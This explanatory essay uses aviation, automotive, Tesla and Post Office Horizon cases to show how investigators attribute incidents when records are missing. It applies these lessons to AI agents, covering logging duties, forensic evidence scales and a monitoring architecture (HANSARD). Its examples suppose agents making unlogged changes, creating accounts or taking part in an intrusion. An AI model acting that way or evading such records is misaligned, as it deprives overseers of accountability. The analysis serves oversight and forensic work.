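On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The flight recorders and the manufacturer's simulations showed that the aircraft's flight-control computers had commanded the dive. Two minutes earlier, one of three sensor units had begun sending false values, including for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The computers compared readings from all three units, and if either of the first two units' readings differed too much from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings as valid. A false value could therefore get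 through if it arrived 1.2 seconds after an earlier one, and the computers responded by pushing the nose down.

The faulty unit could record its own faults, but its memory contained no fault messages from the incident. Investigators worked out what had gone wrong inside the unit from the false values it sent. Many were correct measurements with the wrong label, as if an altitude had been labelled as an angle of attack. This suggested that the fault was in the module that combined values with labels. The same module handled the storage of fault messages, so their absence was another symptom of the problem.

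Three cases of this fault were known worldwide, and two involved the same unit, although more than 8,000 units of this model were in service. If the three faults had occurred at random, the chance of at least two involving the same unit would be about 1 in 2,700, assuming all the units flew for similar periods. The ATSB concluded that something about the hardware of the affected units had probably made them susceptible.

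Other coincidences were less informative. In all three cases, the faulty unit was in the first of the aircraft's three sensor positions. Chance alone would put all three faults in the same position one time in nine, and investigators found nothing unusual about the wiring there. All three cases happened within 1,000 kilometres of Learmonth in Western Australia, near a powerful naval radio station.

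The station attracted public interest as a possible cause, and investigators checked this in several ways. They calculated that an industry standard for aircraft equipment required the unit to withstand a current 25,000 times stronger than the station could have produced in it on the day of the accident. They flew the same aircraft over the station while it was transmitting and found no effect. The station had also used the same frequency for more than ten years without known problems in the many other aircraft with these units. A second radio site nearby was not transmitting during the accident, so it couldn't have caused all three faults.

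Investigators also examined software faults. Maintenance staff had installed a new version of the unit's software between its two incidents, so corrupted software is a poor explanation for both. A bug in the shared program should have affected many more units. Investigators exposed the unit to heat, vibration and electrical interference, but the fault did not return. The ATSB rated most possible triggers "very unlikely" and interference from the aircraft's own systems "unlikely".

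The only possible trigger left was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip. Even with no other candidate remaining, the ATSB found too little evidence to judge how likely this was, because nobody had tested the affected units with particles. In 2005, the manufacturer had tested another unit with the same type of processor module. Its software became corrupted after about a minute, but it did not send false values like those on flight 72.

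An expert told the ATSB that the best test was to expose the affected units to a wide range of particle energies. The unit's manufacturer and Airbus opposed this, partly because a more common failure might keep stopping the test before the rare fault appeared. A successful test would have shown only that a particle could cause the fault, much as rerunning an agent shows only what it can do. But that result would have made a particle a much stronger candidate, since every other attempt to reproduce the fault had failed.

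An earlier chance to investigate the unit came in September 2006, during the first known incident, when the crew switched it off and the false values stopped. Maintenance staff then tested the unit, found no problem and returned it to service. The ATSB thought this was reasonable given the information available at the time, because equipment faults are common and this one had not affected the aircraft's flight path.

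Preventing another dive did not require investigators to identify the trigger. According to the ATSB, Airbus redesigned how its computers handled angle-of-attack readings so that false values from one unit could no longer cause the same accident. The unit's manufacturer also agreed to improve its fault detection.

### Toyota's missing trouble codes

An electronic fault may also leave no record because the system was not designed to detect it. In 2010, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA engineers to investigate complaints that Toyota cars had accelerated without the driver's command. Investigators had already identified two mechanical causes, accelerator pedals that stuck and pedals that became trapped. NASA had to determine whether the electronic throttle control, which sets how far the engine's throttle opens, could also be a cause.

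A car's computer normally stores a trouble code when it detects an electronic fault. According to critics at Safety Research & Strategies (2011), NASA focused on whether the electronics could open the throttle without a command from the driver and without storing a code. If such a fault existed, the absence of a code would not be evidence that the electronics had worked properly.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes a branching diagram of possible causes that divided the car's functions into nine areas, including the throttle, pedal and cruise control. NASA's engineers used it to decide what to do about each possible cause. Starting from everything that could open a throttle is safer than starting from a few suspected parts. However, the diagram did not always go down to individual components, so it could cover every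 function and still omit a way for one part to fail.

The team also reviewed 280,000 lines of software and examined nine cars whose owners had complained, according to MPR News' *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas* (2011). The team exposed vehicles to electromagnetic radiation to see whether it would make them accelerate.

Nine cars are enough to find a common defect but not a rare one. If one in five of the cars in the complaints had a particular electrical defect, nine randomly chosen cars would all lack it about 13% of the time. If only one in 50 had it, they would all lack it about 83% of the time. The software review is better evidence about programming mistakes, since cars with the same software would share them, but it can't reveal a damaged wire.

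The US Department of Transportation reported that Michael Kirsch of NASA said his team "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, making a much stronger claim: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Kirsch's finding would establish LaHood's claim only if the search had covered every possible electronic fault.

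Safety Research & Strategies argues that NASA's findings contradict the idea that an electronic fault would always leave a trouble code. It points to scenarios in which the engine could speed up, or the throttle could open to varying degrees against the driver's command, without setting a code. Even if NASA is right that electronics were not a likely cause of the largest throttle openings, the kind that involved reports of ineffective brakes, that doesn't rule out an electronic cause for a smaller surge.

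### Crash data that Tesla could not find

The Toyota investigation involved a dispute over faults that might have left no record. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the car had made a detailed record, but the two sides spent years disputing what had happened to that record.

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S driven by George McGee ran through a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 miles an hour, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The collision killed Naibel Benavides. Her family's lawyers blamed Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, arguing before the trial that it had detected the Tahoe and failed to warn McGee. Tesla denied nearly all the allegations and emphasised that it told drivers in its manuals to be ready to intervene at all times, Fortune (2025) reported.

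Recorded data from the car's sensors could help test the claim about detection. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025) quotes a Washington Post report that Tesla said it couldn't find the data. The lawyers then asked a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovered data from damaged Teslas, to examine a forensic copy of the car's Autopilot computer. Within minutes, he found the data, which the computer had marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the car's collision report moments after the crash.

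Electrek (2025) gives a more detailed timeline based on the trial transcript. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car combined its video and other sensor data into one file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* notes that Tesla's cars routinely did this at the time. The lack of an ordinary file on the car was therefore a reason to check the server rather than a sign that the data had never existed.

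Marking a file for deletion often leaves its contents on the disk until the computer reuses the space, so PC Gamer suggests that switching on the recovered computer near an internet connection was probably a bad idea. Examining a copy avoided the risk of the computer changing the original.

The recovered data proves that a record existed and that Tesla had received it, but doesn't by itself show why Tesla failed to produce it. Electrek describes a deliberate campaign to mislead the police and the family, but a company could also miss a file because it searched poorly. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know who searched Tesla's server, what they searched for and what they found.

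The case ended in a $243 million ruling against Tesla in 2025. Even a complete crash file could not have settled the whole dispute, because sensor data can help show what Autopilot detected but not how much responsibility belongs to the driver or to Tesla.

### Shortfalls in Post Office branches

In the British Post Office cases, the people accused had much less chance of finding the missing evidence. Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supported. If a branch had less money than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office held the branch's manager, known as a sub-postmaster, responsible for the shortfall. Some lost their jobs or faced prosecution.

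A shortfall occurs when a branch holds less money than its calculated balance. It can mean that money is missing or that the calculation is wrong. The manager might have stolen the money or made a mistake at the counter. A software fault could also have created a false balance, or someone with remote access could have changed the branch's data.

In a group case brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court examined whether the Post Office's Horizon software was "robust" and whether its faults could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, according to a document from the public Post Office Inquiry. The court also examined remote access and what information was available.

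In the High Court's *Bates & others -v- Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser concluded on 16 December that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The sub-postmasters' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), describe the outcome in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* as a ruling in their clients' favour. In 2021, the Court of Appeal ruled that Post Office prosecutions had been an abuse.

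Showing that a bug could cause a shortfall doesn't prove that it caused a particular one. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, lists the years in which the bugs occurred, which helps to narrow the possibilities. If a bug first appeared in 2010, it can't explain a shortfall in 2005. But a year with no known bugs may still have had some that nobody discovered.

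The overall reliability of a system like Horizon can also mislead investigators. Suppose a system processes 50 million transactions a week and creates a false shortfall once in every 10 million. It is right 99.99999% of the time but still creates five false shortfalls a week. If thefts cause another two shortfalls, five of the seven (about 71%) come from the software. An investigator who knew only that the system was very reliable might blame the managers for all seven.

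If a support worker changed a branch's data remotely and the system recorded the change under the manager's account, the log would appear to incriminate the manager. Investigators face the same problem when an agent uses its user's account. To resolve it, they need a record of who was connected to the system, which someone outside the branch would probably hold.

### The presumption that a computer was working

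English criminal law made these explanations harder to raise. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a statement from a computer document to prove that the computer had been operating properly and that nobody had used it improperly.

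Computer Weekly attributes the change to a recommendation by the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform. A practical argument for the presumption is that courts use computer records in many routine cases, and requiring expert evidence about every till or telephone bill would be slow and expensive even when nobody doubts the record.

If the defence can show that the software may not have been working correctly, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was, according to the Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence*. This protection is useful only if the defence can get the necessary evidence. A sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall would not usually have access to the supplier's error records or the program's source code. In their submission to the ministry, academics at Probable Futures cite the sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption as a reason to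 shift the burden.

If a court lacks information about whether the software worked and presumes that it did, the court effectively removes a software fault from the closed-world list of causes, even though nobody has ruled it out. The prosecution then needs to exclude only the remaining explanations.

In January 2025, the ministry asked for views on changing the rule. Justice minister Sarah Sackman, quoted by Computer Weekly, criticised a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. The consultation ended on 15 April 2025, and the ministry's page still lists it as a closed call for evidence issued by the 2024 to 2026 government. Anyone preparing a criminal case would need to check whether the presumption still applies.

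The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including evidence from AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. EWI describes this as an attempt to define the change carefully. The distinction could be hard to apply to an agent's transcript. A stored copy of a command seems to be a recording, while an AI analyst's conclusion about which agent issued it is generated evidence. The agent's explanation of its own command is both, because the model generated the text and other software recorded it.

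### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Completeness of the list of causes | Who held the records | Whether anyone reproduced the proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaerbeek | Experts checked the program and hardware but did not identify what flipped the bit | Election officials had the voters' cards | No |
| Qantas flight 72 | Investigators tested many triggers but left one unresolved | The airline and manufacturers, which cooperated with investigators | Simulations reproduced the dive, but tests did not reproduce the sensor fault |
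| Toyota | Broad, although critics dispute the scope | Toyota had the software, and owners had the cars | NASA found no electronic cause of large accelerations |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | The main dispute was over sharing responsibility between known causes | Tesla had one copy, and another survived in the car | The dispute over the missing data turned on recovery, not reproduction |
| Horizon | The legal presumption could remove software faults from consideration | The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the technical evidence | The court identified bugs, which did not explain each shortfall by themselves |

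In Schaerbeek and the Tesla case, a second copy of the data made the biggest difference. Election officials could recount the cards, so they could correct the count without knowing what had flipped the bit. The lawyers opposing Tesla could challenge the company's claim once they had a copy of the car's computer. Sub-postmasters had no comparable record of what had happened inside Horizon. These cases give operators of AI agents a strong reason to keep a separate copy of important data where neither the agents nor the staff under investigation can change it.

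Reproducing only part of a sequence of events can still be useful. In the Qantas investigation, simulations established that the false readings would make the aircraft dive, even though nobody could make the sensor unit produce them again.

Completeness is the hardest of the three to judge, because an investigator can't count the causes she has missed. The ATSB's treatment of the particle strike is a better model than LaHood's statement about Toyota, because the ATSB left this last candidate unproven even though accepting it would have fully explained the accident.

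## Standards of proof and duties to keep records

The ATSB could leave the cause of the Qantas fault unproven because its job is to prevent accidents, not to determine liability. An operator who suspects an agent has to act sooner, and evidence strong enough to justify shutting the agent down can still be too weak to support a finding that anyone is liable.

Suppose that suspending an agent for a day would cost a company £2,000, and that leaving it running would cost £200,000 if it is behind an intrusion. The company should suspend the agent if the chance that it is responsible is above 1%, because 1% of £200,000 is £2,000. A 20% chance is clearly enough to justify suspension. But a court deciding whether the agent caused the damage would reject the claim on the same evidence, because 20% is well below one half.

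Acting on a claim generally makes sense when the probability that it is true exceeds a ÷ (a + b), where a is the harm from acting wrongly and b is the extra harm from wrongly doing nothing. In a civil case, a mistake in either direction is about equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Courts don't calculate like this, but the formula helps explain why their standards differ.

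### Scales for forensic evidence

Forensic examiners are supposed to leave such decisions to others and report only how strongly their findings support one explanation over another. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' guideline, ENFSI (2024), includes an example scale for expressing likelihood ratios in words.

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first explanation over the second |
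|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–10 | Weak |
| 10–100 | Moderate |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong |

Laboratories may divide the scale into different steps, but each should use one scale for all types of evidence. An examiner can't evaluate the findings without an alternative explanation to compare. ENFSI warns that the alternative "he has nothing to do with it" may produce the largest likelihood ratio without being the most relevant comparison. Investigators of an agent would make the equivalent mistake if they compared the suspected run only with a stranger who had never seen its task, when a second run had the same task.

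ENFSI also distinguishes the source of a trace from the activity that left it. Suppose a new folder contains a passage that only one agent had written. The passage may be very strong evidence that the text came from that agent but weak evidence that the agent created the folder, because other agents could have copied the text from a shared message board. If the dispute is about who created the folder, an examiner shouldn't switch to the easier question of who wrote the text just because the evidence for it is stronger.

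Examiners may use their own experience where they have no published data, but they must express it as a probability, record the basis for it and be able to justify it. ENFSI suggests testing how much the likelihood ratio changes when they vary their estimates. The Leverhulme Research Centre for Forensic Science's *Communicating uncertainty* says they can also report a range, such as 10 to 100 times more support for one explanation than for another. In practice, many digital examiners do none of this. Sunde and Franqueira describe a study in which examiners tended to state categorical conclusions about a single explanation.

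*Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) proposed a seven-level scale for grading digital evidence without likelihood ratios. The levels are based mainly on how easily someone could have tampered with the evidence and whether independent sources agree.

| Level | Meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Incorrect | Contradicts known facts |
| C1 | Highly uncertain | A log with missing entries or signs of tampering |
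| C2 | Somewhat uncertain | One source without protection against tampering |
| C3 | Possible | Harder to tamper with, but insufficient or inconsistent |
| C4 | Probable | A protected source, or several independent unprotected sources that agree |
| C5 | Almost certain | Several independent, protected sources that agree, with small uncertainties |
| C6 | Certain | Tamper-proof and unquestionable, which Casey thought no existing source could be |

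A log that lacks entries for the relevant night would therefore rate only C1, even if the entries simply expired. Cloud audit records and snapshots from a separate backup system could still rate C5 if they agreed.

These levels apply to data, not to conclusions, because people can draw the wrong conclusion from reliable data. In a harassment case that Casey describes, a login record (C3) showed the suspect connected for more than five days, including the time of one of the acts, because the system had failed to record his logout. Another log showed that no programs had been running under his account, and it implicated someone else.

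A revised version in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025) rates the evidence separately under each hypothesis. This is an improvement, but each grade still reflects both how well the evidence fits the hypothesis and how hard it is to fake. A well-protected record that fits two hypotheses equally well could score highly under both, although its likelihood ratio would be 1.

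*A Digital Evidence Certainty Descriptors (DECDs) for digital forensics* (2019) argues that examiners should describe where uncertainty exists instead of quantifying it. Defenders of probability reply that people's difficulty with formal reasoning is a limitation of people, not of the method. The case for quantifying uncertainty is stronger for agents than for human suspects because an examiner can run the same agent hundreds of times and count how often it leaves a trace.

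### Safety investigators and intelligence analysts

Safety investigators do draw conclusions about causes, but for a different purpose from courts. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* describes tests for existence, influence and importance, which the bureau applies before it makes a finding about a possible factor. For an agent that may have caused an outage by changing a setting, the tests would be:

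- **Existence:** Did the agent probably change the setting?
- **Influence:** Would the outage probably not have happened, or have been less serious, without the change?
- **Importance:** Does the factor matter enough for safety to include in the report, even if it fails the influence test?

The influence test can exclude an action that certainly happened, such as a change that a scheduled job would soon have made anyway.

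The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* defines "probable" as a likelihood of 66% or more, a standard between the civil and criminal ones. A factor that fails the influence test may still appear as an "other factor that increased risk". The ATSB also uses this label when there is too little evidence to decide, so the label doesn't rule out that the factor had an influence.

The ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) suit unlogged changes well. Using them, an investigator checks whether anyone observed or recorded the event and, if not, whether there should have been a record. She then lists what she would expect to find if the event had happened, and notes which expectations the evidence meets, which it doesn't, and any unexpected findings.

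A chain of ATSB findings can be less certain than each finding in it. The Parliament of Australia reports that the bureau judges each factor by its link to the next one, whereas inquiries into responsibility usually judge each factor by its direct link to the accident. Suppose an investigator is 70% sure that an ambiguous instruction led an agent to change a setting, and 70% sure that the change caused the outage. Both links pass the ATSB's test. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that the instruction caused the outage in this way is only 49%, which is too low for a civil claim. The bureau claims to use a higher standard than civil courts, but the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) notes that this claim applies to factors relatively close to the accident.

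US intelligence analysts face similar problems when they attribute a cyberattack to a government or group. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets standards for their reports, defines some of the same words differently.

| Expression | ATSB | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost or virtually certain | 99% or more | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90% or more | 80–95% |
| Likely or probable | 66% or more | 55–80% |
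| Unlikely | 33% or less | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less | 5–20% |

An intelligence analyst following ICD 203 would call a 60% chance that an agent made a change "likely", but the ATSB would not. ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, and analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. High confidence usually means that good information from several sources supports a judgement, while low confidence means the information is scant or questionable. An investigator could have high confidence that the chance is about 50%, for example if good records show that two identical runs had equal access.

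### Circumstantial proof in court

In most civil cases in England and the United States, a claimant has to show that an alleged fact is more likely true than not. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some serious allegations, such as fraud. Criminal convictions in both countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally refuse to express as a percentage.

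Circumstantial evidence can meet all these standards, and courts often infer a cause when no direct evidence is available. Australian judges distinguish a chain of evidence from a cable. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove each indispensable link in a chain beyond reasonable doubt, but not each strand of a cable, because the other strands still hold if one breaks. "This run used the account" and "this account deleted the rows" are links in a chain, while a matching file name, time and network address are more like strands of a cable.

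Eliminating other suspects isn't always enough to identify the cause. In 1985, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered why a ship called the Popi M had sunk in calm water. The trial judge found a collision with a submarine extremely improbable but chose it because he had rejected the insurers' explanation of wear and tear. The Lords overruled him because a judge can also find that the claimant hasn't proved any cause. Similarly, an investigator who rules out the nightly job and the engineer hasn't shown that the AI agent made the change, unless she has good reason to think that her list of possible causes is complete.

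American product liability law eases the claimant's burden of proof through the malfunction doctrine, which allows a court to infer a defect without knowing what it was. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law sets two conditions. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not be solely the result of other causes. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), New York's highest court let a case about a fatal house fire go to trial although the family had identified no specific defect in their refrigerator. The defendants argued that the fire started on the stove, but the family's experts had given reasons to rule that out.

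The doctrine would be harder to use against the maker of an agent. The claimant would need to rule out a user's instruction, a planted document and excessive permissions as causes, and most of the evidence needed to do so is in the transcript. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

A criminal defendant who credibly blames malicious software for a deletion doesn't have to prove that the software was there, because the prosecution has to exclude it as a reasonable possibility. A developer could raise the same doubt about an AI agent that was also using their account.

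A proposed US rule, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would cover the output of AI analysts, such as those that searched METR's transcripts, when no expert presents it in court. The output would have to pass the tests that apply to an expert witness, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force and, on the normal timetable, could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

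### Who bears the cost of a missing log

Under ordinary rules, a missing log disadvantages whoever needed it as proof. Casey describes a 1995 murder case in which the suspect's alibi depended largely on when someone had last configured a network device. The device took its time from a computer the suspect controlled, and investigators hadn't collected that computer in their initial search, so nobody could establish whether he had faked the time. The alibi remained unconfirmed, and he was convicted.

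In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant electronic evidence once it faces or expects a lawsuit. The court can penalise the party for losing that evidence only if it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. A judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. If a company's logs expire under its normal 30-day policy before anyone complains, the claimant usually has to make its case without them.

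The European Union's product liability law, Directive 2024/2853, moves part of this burden to the defendant. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets.

Article 10 requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant doesn't disclose that evidence. They must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, courts must presume that the defect caused the damage.

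A further presumption, the most relevant to agents, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The court must then presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The argument for requiring developers and operators to keep records is that they decide what to record and can record it cheaply, while an injured person often can't get the evidence at all. In the Post Office Horizon cases, the law presumed that the computer worked, and the sub-postmasters lacked the records to show otherwise. Without a penalty for missing records, a company may benefit from keeping few logs, because a detailed log could prove a claim against it.

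The objection to presuming that the agent was responsible when a log is missing is that records also disappear for innocent reasons. Suppose the relevant log is missing in 40% of cases where a company's agent was responsible and in 20% of cases where it wasn't. A missing log then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the initial chance that the agent was responsible was 20%, the missing log would raise it to 33%, so a court that blamed the company because of the gap alone would be wrong two times out of three. The company may also need the missing log to rebut the presumption.

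The directive avoids some of this unfairness because Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant has. A log that never existed or had expired arguably falls outside it. But that limit also preserves some of the incentive to keep few records. A better-targeted rule would apply the presumption only when the law required the defendant to keep the record, so that companies would know in advance what they had to save.

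The directive wouldn't help many victims of unlogged changes, because only individuals can claim, and lost data counts only if the owner didn't use it for professional purposes. Gupta might have had a claim under such a law if his coding files were purely personal, but a company that lost 100 customer rows would have had no claim. A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would also have made causation easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

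### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires some of the records these claims would depend on. Providers of high-risk AI systems must build in automatic event recording. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

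These duties are not yet fully in effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. An ordinary coding agent on a company server would often fall outside the high-risk category, so its operator might have no duty under the Act to keep its logs.

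Keeping logs for six months would have covered the twelve-week delay before Services Australia heard about the intrusion into its portal. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intruders can go unnoticed and how long lawsuits take. They suggest keeping hashes of the logs for years, which takes little storage. The hashes would show whether a log produced later is genuine, but they can't replace a deleted log. Sardianos and colleagues also object that the Act assumes an operator controls its own logs, whereas several organisations may each hold part of an agent's record.

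### What developers should record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a more detailed set of records. It separates what developers and deployers should include in an incident report from what they should keep for investigators who ask for it.

| Type of record | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs, with times and session identifiers |
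| System | Exact model and system version, and settings such as the random seed | Training details and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Each tool's version, permitted actions and access requirements | The agent's calls, any errors, how it got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

The last item would help most with unlogged changes, because investigators could compare states from just before and after the agent used a tool instead of relying on nightly backups.

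Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping logs longer when an agent handles riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases, even if nobody has reported a problem.

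Keeping complete logs requires storage and risks exposing private messages and company secrets. Some approved customers have agreements under which developers keep no data by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements can prevent a full investigation. They also note that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. Without regulation, Ezell and colleagues' scheme depends on voluntary adoption.

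### HANSARD's evidence grades

Sardianos and colleagues would go further and make the limits on what investigators may conclude depend on which records existed before the incident. In HANSARD, monitors outside the agents' control record each model call, tool call, message between agents, memory update and handover of work. Each finding then receives a grade.

| Grade | Evidence | What it permits |
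|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account based on correlations in the record | Hypotheses only |
| E1 | A sealed record from one monitor, with proof that it is genuine and complete | A description of events and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus replays showing that removing an action makes the harm less likely | A claim about causation |
| E3 | E2, plus independent monitors in separate organisations | Naming the person or organisation responsible |

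A system with no sealed records can't support anything above E0, however carefully somebody investigates later. E2 requires the operator to have saved what a replay needs, and E3 requires organisations to have agreed beforehand to match their records.

The grades would prevent some premature accusations, but they are too strict for many real cases. Unless OpenAI's ordinary transcripts counted as sealed, HANSARD would treat the role of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack as only a hypothesis. Yet the transcripts, the outside storage account and Hugging Face's records all point to those agents. Courts can accept independent records that agree, even if none of them is tamper-proof.

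HANSARD also measures whether a harm depended on several agents together. Investigators replay the incident without each agent, then without any of them, and compare the results:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of v for each agent) ÷ v(all)

Here v is the drop in the probability of harm after removing the agent or agents. Suppose two agents each send the same harmful command, and either command is enough to cause the harm. The harm still happens if one agent is removed but not if both are, so ρ is (1 − 0) ÷ 1, or 1. If the agents work in sequence and removing either one prevents the harm, ρ is (1 − 2) ÷ 1, or −1. When ρ is near 1, the fact that the harm would have happened without a particular agent is not enough to clear that agent.

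Sardianos and colleagues report no test results and describe HANSARD as "an architecture, not a system". They haven't established whether the monitoring overhead is acceptable on a busy system, or how ρ behaves when agents work partly in sequence and partly as substitutes. If a provider changes its model without notice, the replays could become meaningless, and investigators would then have to withhold E2.

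### Applying two standards to svc-build7

An examiner using ENFSI's scale would report that the account's name gives moderately strong support for the first agent run over the nightly job (a ratio of 300) and moderate support for that run over the engineer (a ratio of 30). The name doesn't help distinguish between the two agent runs (a ratio of 1). The examiner wouldn't report a 97% chance that the first run created the account, because that figure depends on the prior weights as well as her findings.

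A civil court would have to combine her report with the other evidence. With both runs on the list, each had a 49.3% chance of having created the account, just below the civil standard. If one company operated both runs, this wouldn't matter, because there is a 98.6% chance that one of them created the account. If two companies each operated one run, a claim against either company would ordinarily fail, even though one of them was almost certainly responsible.

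The file quotes a document that only the first run had read. This could change the result, because it raises the probability that the first run created the account to about 99%. That would be enough to prove that the first company's agent created it, but the claimant would still have to show that the account caused a loss and that the company is legally responsible for it.
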